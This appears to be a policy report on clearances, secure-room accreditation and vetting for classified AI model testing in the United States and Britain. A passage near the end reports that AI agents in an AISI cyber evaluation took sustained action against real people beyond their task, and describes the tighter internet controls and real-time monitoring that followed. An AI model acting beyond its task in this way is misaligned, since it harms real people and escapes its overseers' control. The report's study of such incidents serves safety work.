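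An interim clearance is the only one of these shortcuts that gives a first-time applicant access to classified information. DCSA can grant one to a contractor's employee after its initial checks and withdraw it if the investigation finds a problem. Under the federal rules for contractors, an interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers it only up to the Secret level. An interim clearance could therefore be enough for a Secret cyber test but not for the most sensitive questions about warheads. Agencies decide separately whether to accept an interim clearance for SCI. Interim clearances are least likely to help applicants with complicated histories, who wait longest.

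The quickest option is to find someone who already has a clearance. The time the Defense Department needed to accept a person it had already vetted fell from about 40 days in mid-2019 to one day by early 2026, according to the previous quarter's edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The figure rose slightly in the next quarter. It covers only moves within the department at the same or a lower level, and the council does not yet have reliable data for the rest of the government.

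Someone with an Energy Department Q clearance can typically get a Top Secret clearance at another agency, and vice versa. Some projects or kinds of information may require further review, according to ClearanceJobs. An NSA analyst who joins a nuclear-related test of an AI model could therefore avoid a second full investigation, but would still need separate approvals for nuclear secrets.

An unresolved alert can delay a transfer even if the alert turns out to be trivial. LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech said such alerts had delayed employees moving to new positions or programs (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Contractors want DCSA to publish how long it takes to resolve them. The intelligence agencies are planning a shared system for vetting records, but in March the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had no date for it.

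### What the waits mean for hiring AI specialists

No public statistics show how long AI specialists wait for clearance, how many fail or how many refuse to apply. The available figures cover the general workforce. In September 2026, CISA, one of the agencies building the classified cyber benchmark, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before, prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. It is unclear whether any of the 250 would work on AI.

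Citizenship is the firmest limit, because other agencies generally require it, as the Energy Department does. Contractor rules allow a narrow exception for foreigners with rare and urgently needed skills, but it goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence material. Permanent residents count as foreigners under these rules, even after years at an American AI company, and usually have to wait five years after getting a green card before applying for citizenship. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, so the rule probably excludes a larger share of them than of police officers, for example. Nobody has published a count of the people this rule has kept out of classified AI testing.

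US citizens with relatives, property or close contacts abroad can get clearances, but these ties count under the guidelines as a possible source of pressure. If a machine learning engineer's parents live in China, investigators have more to check and the adjudicator has more to consider. Many such applicants plausibly end up in the slowest tenth, although DCSA does not publish times by reason for delay.

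Past drug use does not automatically disqualify an applicant, and adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was. But federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who still uses illegal drugs. The Energy Department tests applicants for Q and L clearances and can test holders at random. California, where many AI companies are based, has legalized marijuana, but clearance decisions follow federal law. Some specialists may therefore have to stop using marijuana well before applying, and others may decide not to apply.

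Lower government pay makes the wait harder to accept. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Candidates who would accept the lower salary may be less willing to spend their first eight months without access to the most interesting part of the job. The Performance Accountability Council says "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work because of vetting, but it doesn't say how many.

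The employer also pays new staff while they wait for clearance. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for a CAISSI employee, 243 days cost about $166,000. Ten such hires would cost $1.7 million, a sixth of the center's annual budget. These are upper estimates, because most of CAISSI's work is unclassified and new staff could do it in the meantime. The loss would be greater for a contractor that hired people only for classified tests.

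Eight months is also far longer than the 30 days of early access to a new model. A specialist who applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and waited 243 days would have received a clearance in July 2026, after the company had released Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. The clearance would still be useful for later models, so the wait mostly delays building a team rather than every test.

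Agencies could avoid some of this delay by having AI engineers without clearances write the testing software and try it on harmless questions, then having scientists who already have clearances run it on the classified ones. The engineers still could not see why a classified test had gone wrong, as happened with Anthropic's staff and NNSA. At least one person with a clearance therefore needs to know AI models well. An agency can save the most time by training someone who already has a clearance or by sponsoring an AI specialist for one long before the first test.

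## Accrediting rooms and computers for classified AI tests

A cleared team still needs an accredited room and an authorized computer. The room usually takes longer. Contractors report waiting about a year or more for a SCIF, while DCSA reports an average of 64 days to authorize a contractor's computer system. The government does not appear to publish an average for rooms, so the figures for rooms come from contractors and consultants, some of whom sell secure space or advice about it.

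### How a room becomes a SCIF

*ICD 705*, a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lets the head of each intelligence agency accredit sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The head may delegate this power to one named person, the Accrediting Official. The building standards are in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, whose version 1.5 dates from March 2020.

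| Step | What happens | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A government agency confirms that the work needs SCI | The sponsoring agency |
| Concept approval | The Accrediting Official agrees that the need is real and that no existing SCIF can meet it | The Accrediting Official |
| Design | Architects submit plans based on a risk assessment | The Accrediting Official, and a specialist on electronic emissions |
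| Construction security plan | The site security manager sets out who may work on the site and how to protect it | The Accrediting Official |
| Building | Contractors build the room under the site security manager's supervision | The Accrediting Official, usually on the manager's advice |
| Inspection | Inspectors check the walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing | The inspectors, who can demand corrections |
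| Decision | The Accrediting Official accredits the room or refuses | The Accrediting Official; waiving a requirement takes the agency head |

The emissions specialist deals with TEMPEST, the government's name for the risk that an eavesdropper could reconstruct data from faint signals given off by electronic equipment. According to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), this specialist is a government employee who makes the final decision on any TEMPEST protection a room needs. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that a risk assessment tool under development tended to rate every situation as high risk, which would force companies to overspend on rebuilding rooms.

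Late changes are expensive because builders may have to reopen a finished wall. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* therefore recommends bringing the site security manager into design meetings, not just reviews of finished plans.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accredits SCIFs for the Pentagon and its contractors. The Commerce Department has no intelligence agency of its own, so CAISI would have to ask another department's Accrediting Official to accredit a new room, or borrow one that is already accredited.

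### How long a SCIF takes and what it costs

The most detailed evidence on waiting times comes from MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, gathered evidence from 105 companies, universities and industry groups in the second half of 2025. These organizations reported that accreditation took from several months to over a year. Most blamed uneven practice among DIA's regional offices rather than the standards. One company submitted the same documents as another site but waited three times as long because its regional office required different evidence. Another had a finished room and cleared engineers but waited months to start work without being told why.

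Other estimates are longer. An industry representative told NISPPAC that accreditation took 12 to 18 months. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, from Area Development, a trade magazine about business locations, gives 24 to 36 months. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, says the whole process from building to accreditation can take several years. The estimates probably differ partly because some include construction and others don't.

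These are all industry estimates, and companies waiting for approval have a reason to emphasize delays. But officials have not published figures that contradict the estimates. Even the number of SCIFs is uncertain. GAO recommended a plan to make accrediting agencies report their inventories on time, and lists the recommendation as only partly addressed.

Official cost figures are also missing. Plante Moran says companies may have to invest "millions" before they know whether they have won the contract that would pay for the room. If CAISSI built a SCIF for an assumed $3 million, it would spend almost a third of its annual budget before buying any computers.

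### Energy Department rooms for Restricted Data

The Energy Department's security offices approve rooms for Restricted Data under the department's own physical security orders. These rooms do not have to be SCIFs, because nuclear weapons information is not intelligence material. Staff normally work in a "limited area", where guards or locks control entry and uncleared visitors need an escort. To leave classified papers or computers out overnight, they generally need a vault-type room, which has a combination lock and an alarm that detects movement or a break through the walls.

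Some tests would need both kinds of approval. For example, an evaluator might compare a model's answer about uranium enrichment with intelligence on another country's program. The Energy Department can arrange this internally because it has both an intelligence office and nuclear security offices. It does not appear to publish how long either approval takes.

### When an AI company needs a facility clearance

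A developer that only supplies a model may not need a facility clearance, for example if NSA runs the model on its own computers and tells the company nothing classified. The company needs a clearance before its employees can see classified questions, replies or results. Anthropic's uncleared staff could not see these in NNSA's tests.

The company may not need its own secure room, because some cleared contractors do all their classified work at other sites. This arrangement would suit an AI developer that wanted to send a few engineers to a government SCIF. DCSA set up a center in 2019 to oversee contractors that work this way, but GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that participants in all 12 of its focus groups with DCSA's regional staff complained that the center had too few staff.

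DCSA handles an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts. It works for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the Department of Homeland Security, which houses CISA. A contractor working for CAISI or CISA would therefore normally go through DCSA. The Energy Department is not on GAO's list of agencies that use DCSA because it clears its own contractors. In fiscal 2025, DCSA spent over $160 million on industrial security and had more than 470 people working on it.

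A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company's application and show that the company needs classified information, usually with a contract form called a DD-254. Contractors told MITRE that agencies rarely issue this form before awarding the contract, so a newcomer often has to wait for permission to start work it has already won.

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends a welcome email that starts the countdown to two deadlines. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, the company has until day 20 to submit its governance documents and forms. By day 45 it must submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers, who need clearances of their own. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contained errors or were incomplete. Companies did not dispute this, but complained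 that DCSA often pointed out one error at a time.

DCSA does not appear to publish a current average for facility clearances. *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*, by ISI Defense, a company that sells compliance services, puts it at 120 to 180 days or more. In a June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set targets for the coming years of completing the vetting within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These targets may not include the managers' personal clearances, which the plan covers under a separate heading and which can take months.

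The Pentagon is also trying to speed up security clearances for startups. In September, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced a prototype contract model for this purpose, according to Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. The unit had not yet asked companies for proposals.

### Foreign investors and customers

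DCSA must also decide whether foreign owners, lenders or business partners could influence a company enough to threaten the secrets it holds. This matters for AI developers because several of the largest have taken money from Persian Gulf sovereign wealth funds and sell to customers worldwide.

Foreign investment does not rule out a clearance. The remedy depends on how much control the investor has:

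- If the investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution barring it from classified information may be enough.
- If the investor has a seat on the board but not control, the company usually signs a security control agreement.
- If the investor controls the company, it may have to accept a stricter special security agreement or hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

A company under a special security agreement may also need a finding that giving it the most sensitive material serves the national interest. For Restricted Data, the Energy Department must agree. A foreign-controlled developer could therefore be eligible for a Secret cyber test but not for a nuclear one.

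The paperwork can be a problem even if the foreign stake is small. One question on the government's form covers any agreements with foreign persons. Jane Dinkel, an industry member of NISPPAC, said that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements. An AI company with thousands of foreign business customers might find the question especially hard to answer. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days, so a developer that raises money often could have to file reports regularly.

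MITRE found that review and mitigation commonly took 40 weeks or more. DCSA now aims to put any required mitigation in place in an average of 45 days. Even if DCSA misses that target by a wide margin, the improvement would be large.

### Authorizing the computer

The authorization to operate follows a procedure that NIST calls the Risk Management Framework. In outline:

1. The system's owner describes the system and estimates the harm from a leak, an alteration of the data or an outage.
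2. The owner chooses security measures from a government catalog and installs them.
3. An assessor checks whether the measures work.
4. A senior official, the authorizing official, weighs the remaining risks and approves or rejects the system.
5. The owner monitors the system and reports important changes, which can reopen the decision.

An agency appoints the authorizing official for its own systems, while DCSA fills this role for most contractors. In March 2026, a DCSA official told NISPPAC that authorization took an average of 64 days, against a limit of 90. DCSA had authorized 548 systems so far that fiscal year and was overseeing about 4,550. Most of these are probably ordinary office computers and small networks, so a cluster of AI servers could take longer to authorize.

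For leased classified facilities and fast-tracked connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, the 64 days are also only part of the wait, because several other offices must approve their parts before DCSA begins. MITRE's interviewees said getting a SIPRNet connection frequently took two years. A classified AI test can avoid this delay by running on a standalone system, although staff at other sites then have to travel to use it.

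Some DCSA regions will not accept the computer's paperwork until the room has full approval, while others review the two in parallel. If approval takes 12 months for the room and 64 days for the computer, reviewing them in parallel saves about two months.

### Hardware, files and updates for a frontier model

A large AI model needs much more electricity and cooling than an ordinary classified office provides. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. No single AI chip has that much memory, so the model has to be divided among several. A server with eight recent chips can hold one copy, but it draws 10 kilowatts or more and needs strong cooling. New ducts may have to pass through a SCIF's walls, and the standards require bars or grilles on openings larger than 96 square inches. Adding a server can therefore require new approval from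 the Accrediting Official.

The amount of hardware also affects how much testing fits into the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409. CyberDualEval, for example, has 1,290 test items. If each took half an hour and the system could run only one at a time, the full test would take 27 days. Running eight at once would cut this to less than three and a half days.

Copying the model is quick by comparison, since a terabyte takes less than three hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Getting permission to bring the files onto a classified system will probably take longer, because security staff have to check them for malicious software. Some older file formats for AI models can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, so testers should ask for a format that contains only the model's weights.

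Getting information out of a classified system is harder than getting it in. Every log or score might contain a secret, so someone has to review it, and any automatic link to a less secret network needs a "cross-domain solution", a guarded connection that checks what passes through. One company told MITRE that a connection took months to approve, although a similar one built by another program the year before had been approved in weeks. Cross-domain solutions also often remove the labels that show how secret a document is, and staff have to put them back by hand. For a short test, having a trained reviewer release a one-page summary may be faster than setting up a new connection.

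Updates are also a problem because AI software changes constantly. According to MITRE, some of DCSA's regional officials demand a complete new authorization for a routine operating system upgrade, while others accept a security scan and a plan for fixing any weaknesses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 a little over ten weeks apart. If each new model required another 64-day authorization, approval would take about nine of those weeks. It would be better to authorize the server and its software once, with a rule that lets testers replace the model as they would a data file.

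Testers also need a plan for answers classified above the level the computer is authorized to hold. A model on a Secret system might produce a Top Secret answer, which officials would treat as a spill. The agency that owns the information would then decide whether technicians may clean the drive or must destroy it. Solid-state drives are difficult to erase reliably, and contractors complained in March that work on rules for cleaning them had stalled at the Pentagon. The Energy Department said it had finished its own procedures. The expensive AI chips probably wouldn't have to be destroyed, because their memory empties when the power is off, but the test would stop during the cleanup.

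### Testing without the internet

Many AI evaluations now use agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents on a classified system cannot search the live web, since even a search query could reveal a secret. Tests that need live search have to be changed or run elsewhere.

| Test | On an isolated system | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions graded by cleared experts | Works normally | None needed |
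| Attack on a practice network | Works if the whole network is inside | Copy in the target and all software the agent may need |
| Research task with web search | Fails, or understates the model's ability | Provide a stored collection of web pages |
| Answers graded by another AI model | Fails if the grader is an online service | Bring in a copy of the grader |
| Test of the developer's safeguards | Incomplete if some safeguards run on the developer's servers | Test the public service separately with unclassified questions |
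| Comparison of people using AI with people using only the internet | Does not work as designed | Run it on an unclassified system |

Cyber tests are especially sensitive to small omissions from the test environment. An agent on an isolated system may try to download a common programming tool, fail, and abandon an attack that would have worked with internet access. If testers see only the final score, they may conclude that the model lacks the skill. A low score on an isolated system is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score on a connected one.

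Testers can measure this effect by giving the model the same unclassified tasks on both systems. If it solves 60% of them with internet access and 40% without, they know the isolated test understates its ability. They can add the missing tools before using the classified questions. This check is inexpensive and would also reveal mistakes in how engineers installed the model.

An agent told to attack a practice network cannot attack a real company by mistake if no connection leads outside. But if the test system is connected to a larger classified network, the agent may be able to reach machines that are even more important to protect. A standalone system is safer for such tests and faster to approve.

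### Alternatives to a new building

An agency or company can often avoid building a SCIF by leasing one, getting a space accredited temporarily, sharing another organization's room or using a classified commercial cloud.

The Pentagon calls leasing Classified Infrastructure as a Service. A provider rents an accredited room, often connected to classified networks, to companies with facility clearances. Congress created a pilot program for this in the 2025 defense authorization act, and DCSA has since announced a design that stores no data on site and connects users to a cloud under a single authorization. Leasing might suit a small company that writes or grades tests. However, some agencies do not let contractors rent SCIF space, and Area Development warns that providers are few and prices tend to be high. One company told MITRE that a provider had demanded a nonrefundable fee just to reserve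 space for a bid, though MITRE could not verify this.

Temporary accreditation is mainly useful for short meetings or urgent military work. US Marines set up a temporary SCIF at Gwangju Air Base in South Korea for a 2023 exercise. Under the intelligence agencies' standards, a "temporary secure working area" can be accredited for up to 12 months, but its use for SCI must stay under 40 hours a month. That might be enough time for a panel of experts to grade a model's answers, but not to test an agent that runs for days.

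The Pentagon also plans about 50 mobile SCIFs with "related information systems" for companies that lack secure space (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). The project began only in September 2026. The rooms could help with grading and meetings, but they might not have enough power for AI servers.

Government policy allows joint use of an existing SCIF, and about two-thirds of the contractors that answered MITRE's questionnaire had a joint-use agreement. Approval can be slow. Four companies reported an average approval time of 10 weeks, and the longest reported wait was 52 weeks. In one case, the owner of an accredited room agreed to share it and offered to put the protections in writing, but DCSA objected to the arrangements for one door. The company built another SCIF in the same building.

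Agencies are also supposed to accept each other's accreditations, but MITRE heard of a SCIF that had operated for years under one military service and still needed new approval when another service's staff joined the work. Even people who can enter a shared room may lack access to the network they need. These problems could affect TRAINS Taskforce members if they tried to run a joint test in one agency's building. The Pentagon says it has enough SCIFs overall, which MITRE did not verify. If that is true, the problem is that people lack access in the places where they need it.

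Classified commercial clouds are the most promising option for the largest models, because the provider supplies the power, cooling and chips. NNSA used one to test Claude. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is working with the defense contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Testers still need an accredited room for their screens and keyboards, but it can be an ordinary secure office.

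Even after DCSA and the Pentagon's network agency have authorized a classified cloud, a defense contractor often needs permission from each agency that owns the information. According to MITRE, getting this permission can take months, and it isn't required for classified computers outside the cloud. A government team that uses its own agency's cloud and classified information should need fewer approvals.

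This could save considerable time. An agency that needed 10 weeks to arrange a shared room and then 64 days to authorize a standalone system could be ready in about four and a half months. The first figure comes from only four companies and the second from mostly ordinary computers, so an AI project could easily take longer. Clearing a new contractor at the Top Secret level would still take about eight months, so clearances could then take longer than preparing the room and computer.

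## UK bodies, vetting levels and waiting times

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and some of its posts need no security vetting. For the posts that do, the main obstacle for foreigners is usually that they haven't lived in Britain long enough, whereas American agencies generally require citizenship. The British government says its vetting service meets its targets for speed but refuses to publish how long applicants wait.

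### The four main levels of vetting

Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Most of the information the government handles is Official, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. Vetting levels correspond only loosely to these classifications. The table summarizes the four main vetting levels, using the government's guidance in *National security vetting* (2024).

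| Level | Main checks | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, recent criminal record | Official information; Secret material only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorization |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, a questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5's records | Work near public figures at risk, at certain sensitive sites, or with information of value to terrorists |
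| Security Check (SC) | The same, plus credit history | Regular unsupervised access to Secret material; occasional supervised access to Top Secret |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | The same, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material; any access to Top Secret codeword material |

Every civil servant and government contractor needs BPSS, though it is not formally a clearance. An AISI researcher with only BPSS could run unclassified tests and might, with written permission, attend a supervised session on one Secret question.

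The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) states that CTC "is not designed to manage access to sensitive information", so an evaluator with a CTC has no more right to read Secret test questions than a colleague with only BPSS. CTC might still matter in chemical and biological testing, because a model's detailed answer about a toxin could be valuable to terrorists even if it is not classified Secret.

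An evaluator needs an SC for daily work on Secret tests. An SC also allows occasional supervised access to Top Secret material. Codeword material is open only to people approved for it, much like SCI in the United States. They need a DV for codeword material at the Top Secret level and an enhanced SC at the Secret level.

### How an application proceeds

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, is the government's main vetting provider. Its guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024), describes the process, which in outline is:

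1. The employer acts as sponsor, confirms that the post needs a clearance and carries out the baseline checks.
2. The applicant fills in a security questionnaire.
3. UKSV checks the answers against official records and, for some levels, contacts referees and supervisors.
4. For a DV, an officer interviews the applicant, usually by video and for about three hours.
5. UKSV, the employing department or a shared security unit makes the decision.

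Under the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), the sponsor has to finish only the identity and right-to-work parts of the baseline checks before the vetting application. The employer can check criminal records and past jobs while vetting is under way.

According to the government's *SC* guidance pack for applicants (2024), a person may receive a clearance with restrictions, or one that officials review after 18 months to two years. These options could help AI specialists with complicated backgrounds. For example, a department might clear someone with close relatives in another country but keep that person away from tests that draw on intelligence about that country.

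A person with a clearance can often take it to a new employer. *Aftercare and existing clearances*, the government's guidance on transfers, requires an SC or CTC to be no more than 10 years old, among other conditions. AISI could therefore recruit a cleared specialist from a defense company without starting the vetting again, and its job advertisements list existing clearances as an advantage.

### Waiting times

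The government does not publish current waiting times. When an MP asked in November 2025 for the average wait at each level, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Vetting* (2025) that UKSV was meeting its targets, but gave no averages. Another MP asked in April 2026 about the longest waits of the previous two years. In *Defence* (2026), Jarvis again said that UKSV was meeting its targets, and argued that releasing detailed figures could harm national security by revealing how the safeguards work.

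The most recent published targets appear to be 25 days for a CTC or SC and 95 days for a DV, from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). They may well still apply, because Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, referred to the targets "as set out in the PAC report", apparently a 2023 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

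If so, AISI could plan on about a month for a new SC and a little over three months for a DV, plus the time the applicant spends on the forms. These are targets rather than averages, and Jarvis did not give the share of cases that must meet them, so UKSV could hit its targets while a minority of applicants waited much longer. The Institute for Government says a DV can take more than six months.

Even with that allowance, Britain probably clears people faster than the United States, where defense contractors' staff waited an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. One likely reason is that an SC is mostly record checks, with an interview only in exceptional cases. In the United States, the investigation alone took 44 days for the fastest 90% of Secret-level cases by the end of March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress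 Report*.

Applicants cause some of the delay. UK Security Vetting's undated *Security Clearance Applicant eBook* reports that 80% of applications have missing or incorrect data, and that more than half of cases include unsuitable referees or wrong contact details for referees. Having an AISI security officer check each form before submission might save more time than any reform of the vetting.

### The backlog of the early 2020s

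The government created UK Security Vetting (UKSV) in 2017 from services in the defense and foreign ministries. Two years later the consultants McKinsey called vetting the "worst government shared service", and Deloitte recommended closing UKSV, according to Markson (2025), in *UK Security Vetting hits new modernisation milestone with move to cloud*.

The worst published figures are from 2022. In April of that year, UKSV completed only 7% of DV clearances within 95 days. In September, it completed only 15% of CTC and SC clearances within the 25-day target. By November, these figures had risen to 54% for DV and 36% for CTC and SC. DV renewals took an average of 255 days that month, against a target of 200. The Public Accounts Committee criticized "unacceptable delays" in 2023 and warned that they could stop departments from doing their work.

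A recovery program began that year and reached its final milestone on April 1, 2024. UKSV now handles more than 230,000 cases a year across government, defense, policing and industry. The Institute for Government also says performance has improved, so the recovery is probably real. But the claim that UKSV still meets its targets comes mainly from ministers, and nobody outside government can check it.

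The security argument for withholding the figures is not very convincing. The National Audit Office published monthly percentages and an average in 2023, and the United States publishes averages every quarter, broken down by step. A national average for each level seems unlikely to help a foreign intelligence service, though figures for small groups or unusual cases might.

### The residence rule

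The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published different requirements for how long an applicant for SC clearance must have lived in Britain. According to its *Careers* page in November 2026, a CTC or SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence and a DV at least ten. Two AISI job advertisements from that summer, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, listed five years for an SC.

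The Cabinet Office's 2018 policy requires applicants to have lived in the country long enough for meaningful checks, which may mean 3 to 10 years depending on the level, but it sets no fixed period. Too little residence is "not necessarily a bar", but the department must decide whether it has enough information about the person. The Cabinet Office still listed a policy document of that name among its guidance in December 2026. In *Civil Servants* (July 2025), another minister, Abena Oppong-Asare, repeated the principle and gave three years as the recommended period for a CTC.

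AISI's two-year residence figure is shorter than the government recommends for a CTC, and AISI does not explain the difference. The job advertisement is the one for applicants to go by, because it applies to the particular post. Applicants whose residence falls a little short can ask AISI, since all three of its documents use "usually" or "normally", which leaves room for exceptions.

The rule exists because the British criminal, credit and MI5 records that UKSV can search contain little about someone who has spent most of the past decade elsewhere. This also affects British citizens who have lived abroad, so a Londoner returning after eight years at a California AI company could have more trouble getting SC clearance than a foreign researcher who has spent those years in Cambridge.

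### A foreign specialist newly arrived in Britain

Suppose a Brazilian machine learning researcher who has never lived in Britain moves to London in January 2027. AISI says it can sponsor visas for technical staff. The dates below assume that the researcher stays in the country and that the rules do not change.

| From | Posts that become realistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Technical posts without national security vetting | Needs only BPSS |
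| January 2029 | Possibly posts that need a CTC or SC | Two years, on AISI's careers page |
| January 2030 | Posts that need a CTC | Three years, recommended by the government |
| January 2032 | Posts that need an SC, such as the two advertised in 2026 | Five years, in AISI's advertisements |
| January 2037 | Posts that need a DV | Ten years, on AISI's careers page |

Even for the first step, the employer must obtain documents covering any period of six months or more that the candidate spent abroad in the last three years. The choice of posts may also be narrower than the table suggests, because both advertisements express a "strong preference" for candidates who are eligible for a CTC. This preference appears in a general passage that AISI seems to use for all its vacancies, so a newcomer to Britain could lose out to an equally good candidate who has lived there longer, even for a post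 that needs no vetting.

Nationality matters more outside technical work. AISI's policy and operations staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to stay in Britain indefinitely. A newly arrived Canadian could take such a post, but the Brazilian would normally have to wait.

In the United States, the same researcher would generally have to become a citizen first, usually at least five years after getting a green card. Britain's advantage is therefore clearest for unclassified and Secret work, and may disappear for Top Secret work, since ten years of residence could easily be longer than the American route.

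### Pay and the cost of waiting

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page as updated in 2026. Most offers for the two advertised posts were between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £70,395 is an allowance for technical talent. Without it, AISI would have to offer its most senior specialists an ordinary civil service salary of under £75,000. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector.

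AISI makes appointment to these posts conditional on SC clearance, and UKSV tells applicants not to leave their current jobs until the clearance comes through. An applicant's existing employer therefore generally keeps paying them during the wait, whereas American employers often pay new staff while they wait. AISI may lose candidates to other offers in the meantime. Official policy allows a department to appoint someone before vetting is complete if it has assessed the risk, so AISI could in principle start a badly needed specialist on unclassified work.

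### How AISI gets secret expertise

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an intelligence or defense agency. Like CAISI, it relies on other bodies for most of the secret knowledge needed for a classified test.

AISI's best-documented partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI's cyber team names the NCSC as a collaborator, alongside the British and American governments and AI developers. The team tests models before release and builds practice networks for them to attack. NCSC specialists could help make those networks realistic, for instance by explaining how real intruders behave, without sharing the underlying intelligence with every AISI engineer.

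The clearest example of the NCSC's help is its support in making AISI's own tests safer. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they had the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. With support from the NCSC, it then tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It was ready to resume most evaluations by October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

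This shows that the two bodies work together, but not that they have jointly tested a model. A partnership can consist of advice, shared software or regular meetings, while a joint classified test requires people from both bodies to have access to the same questions and results.

AISI has also had a personal link to GCHQ through Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. By the end of November AISI had two other directors, whose names appear on de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. A former intelligence official knows whom to ask and what to ask, but can't share secrets with colleagues who lack clearance.

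For chemical and biological weapons, AISI's natural partner would be the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For nuclear weapons, it would be the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains Britain's warheads. It is unclear whether either has helped AISI use secret questions to test a model. AISI does not mention them in its public description of itself, but it might leave out partners in secret work.

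Nuclear testing would be the hardest kind to staff from within AISI. Even police officers need a DV for a posting to AWE, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. An evaluator who worked there regularly would probably need one too, which usually requires ten years of residence. It would be easier for AWE's own scientists to question the model and give AISI a summary it could use, as NNSA did for Anthropic. AISI's specialists could still prepare the test software and advise on how to get the best answers from the model.

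### What AISI publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results about named models, including on cyber risks. In 2026 it reported that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These figures help a government estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and AISI can publish them without revealing which weaknesses the models exploited.

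AISI also releases much of its testing software. Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, is free to use, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. A body with secret questions can run them in Inspect on its own classified system without showing them to AISI, so the people who write the software don't need clearances.

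Some results reach the public only in summary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that number does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were. Full details could help attackers until the developer has fixed a vulnerability, so AISI would have good reason to delay publishing them even if they contained no official secrets.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much more AISI withholds, because they cannot tell an unpublished result from a test that never took place. AISI has at least been open about its own failures. It published accounts of both the August incident and the later changes, although it could probably have argued that the details of a cyber test were too sensitive to release.

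The main differences from the American arrangement are:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing center | AISI, £66 million a year | CAISSI, $10 million a year |
| Who can get a clearance | Mainly people with enough years of residence | Citizens, with a narrow exception |
| Cleared staff at the center | Some posts require an SC; total unknown | Unknown |
| Source of cyber secrets | The NCSC is a named partner | NSA, which runs its own tests |
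| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Published test results | Named models, including cyber results | Mainly assessments of Chinese models |
| Published clearance times | None since 2023 | Quarterly averages |

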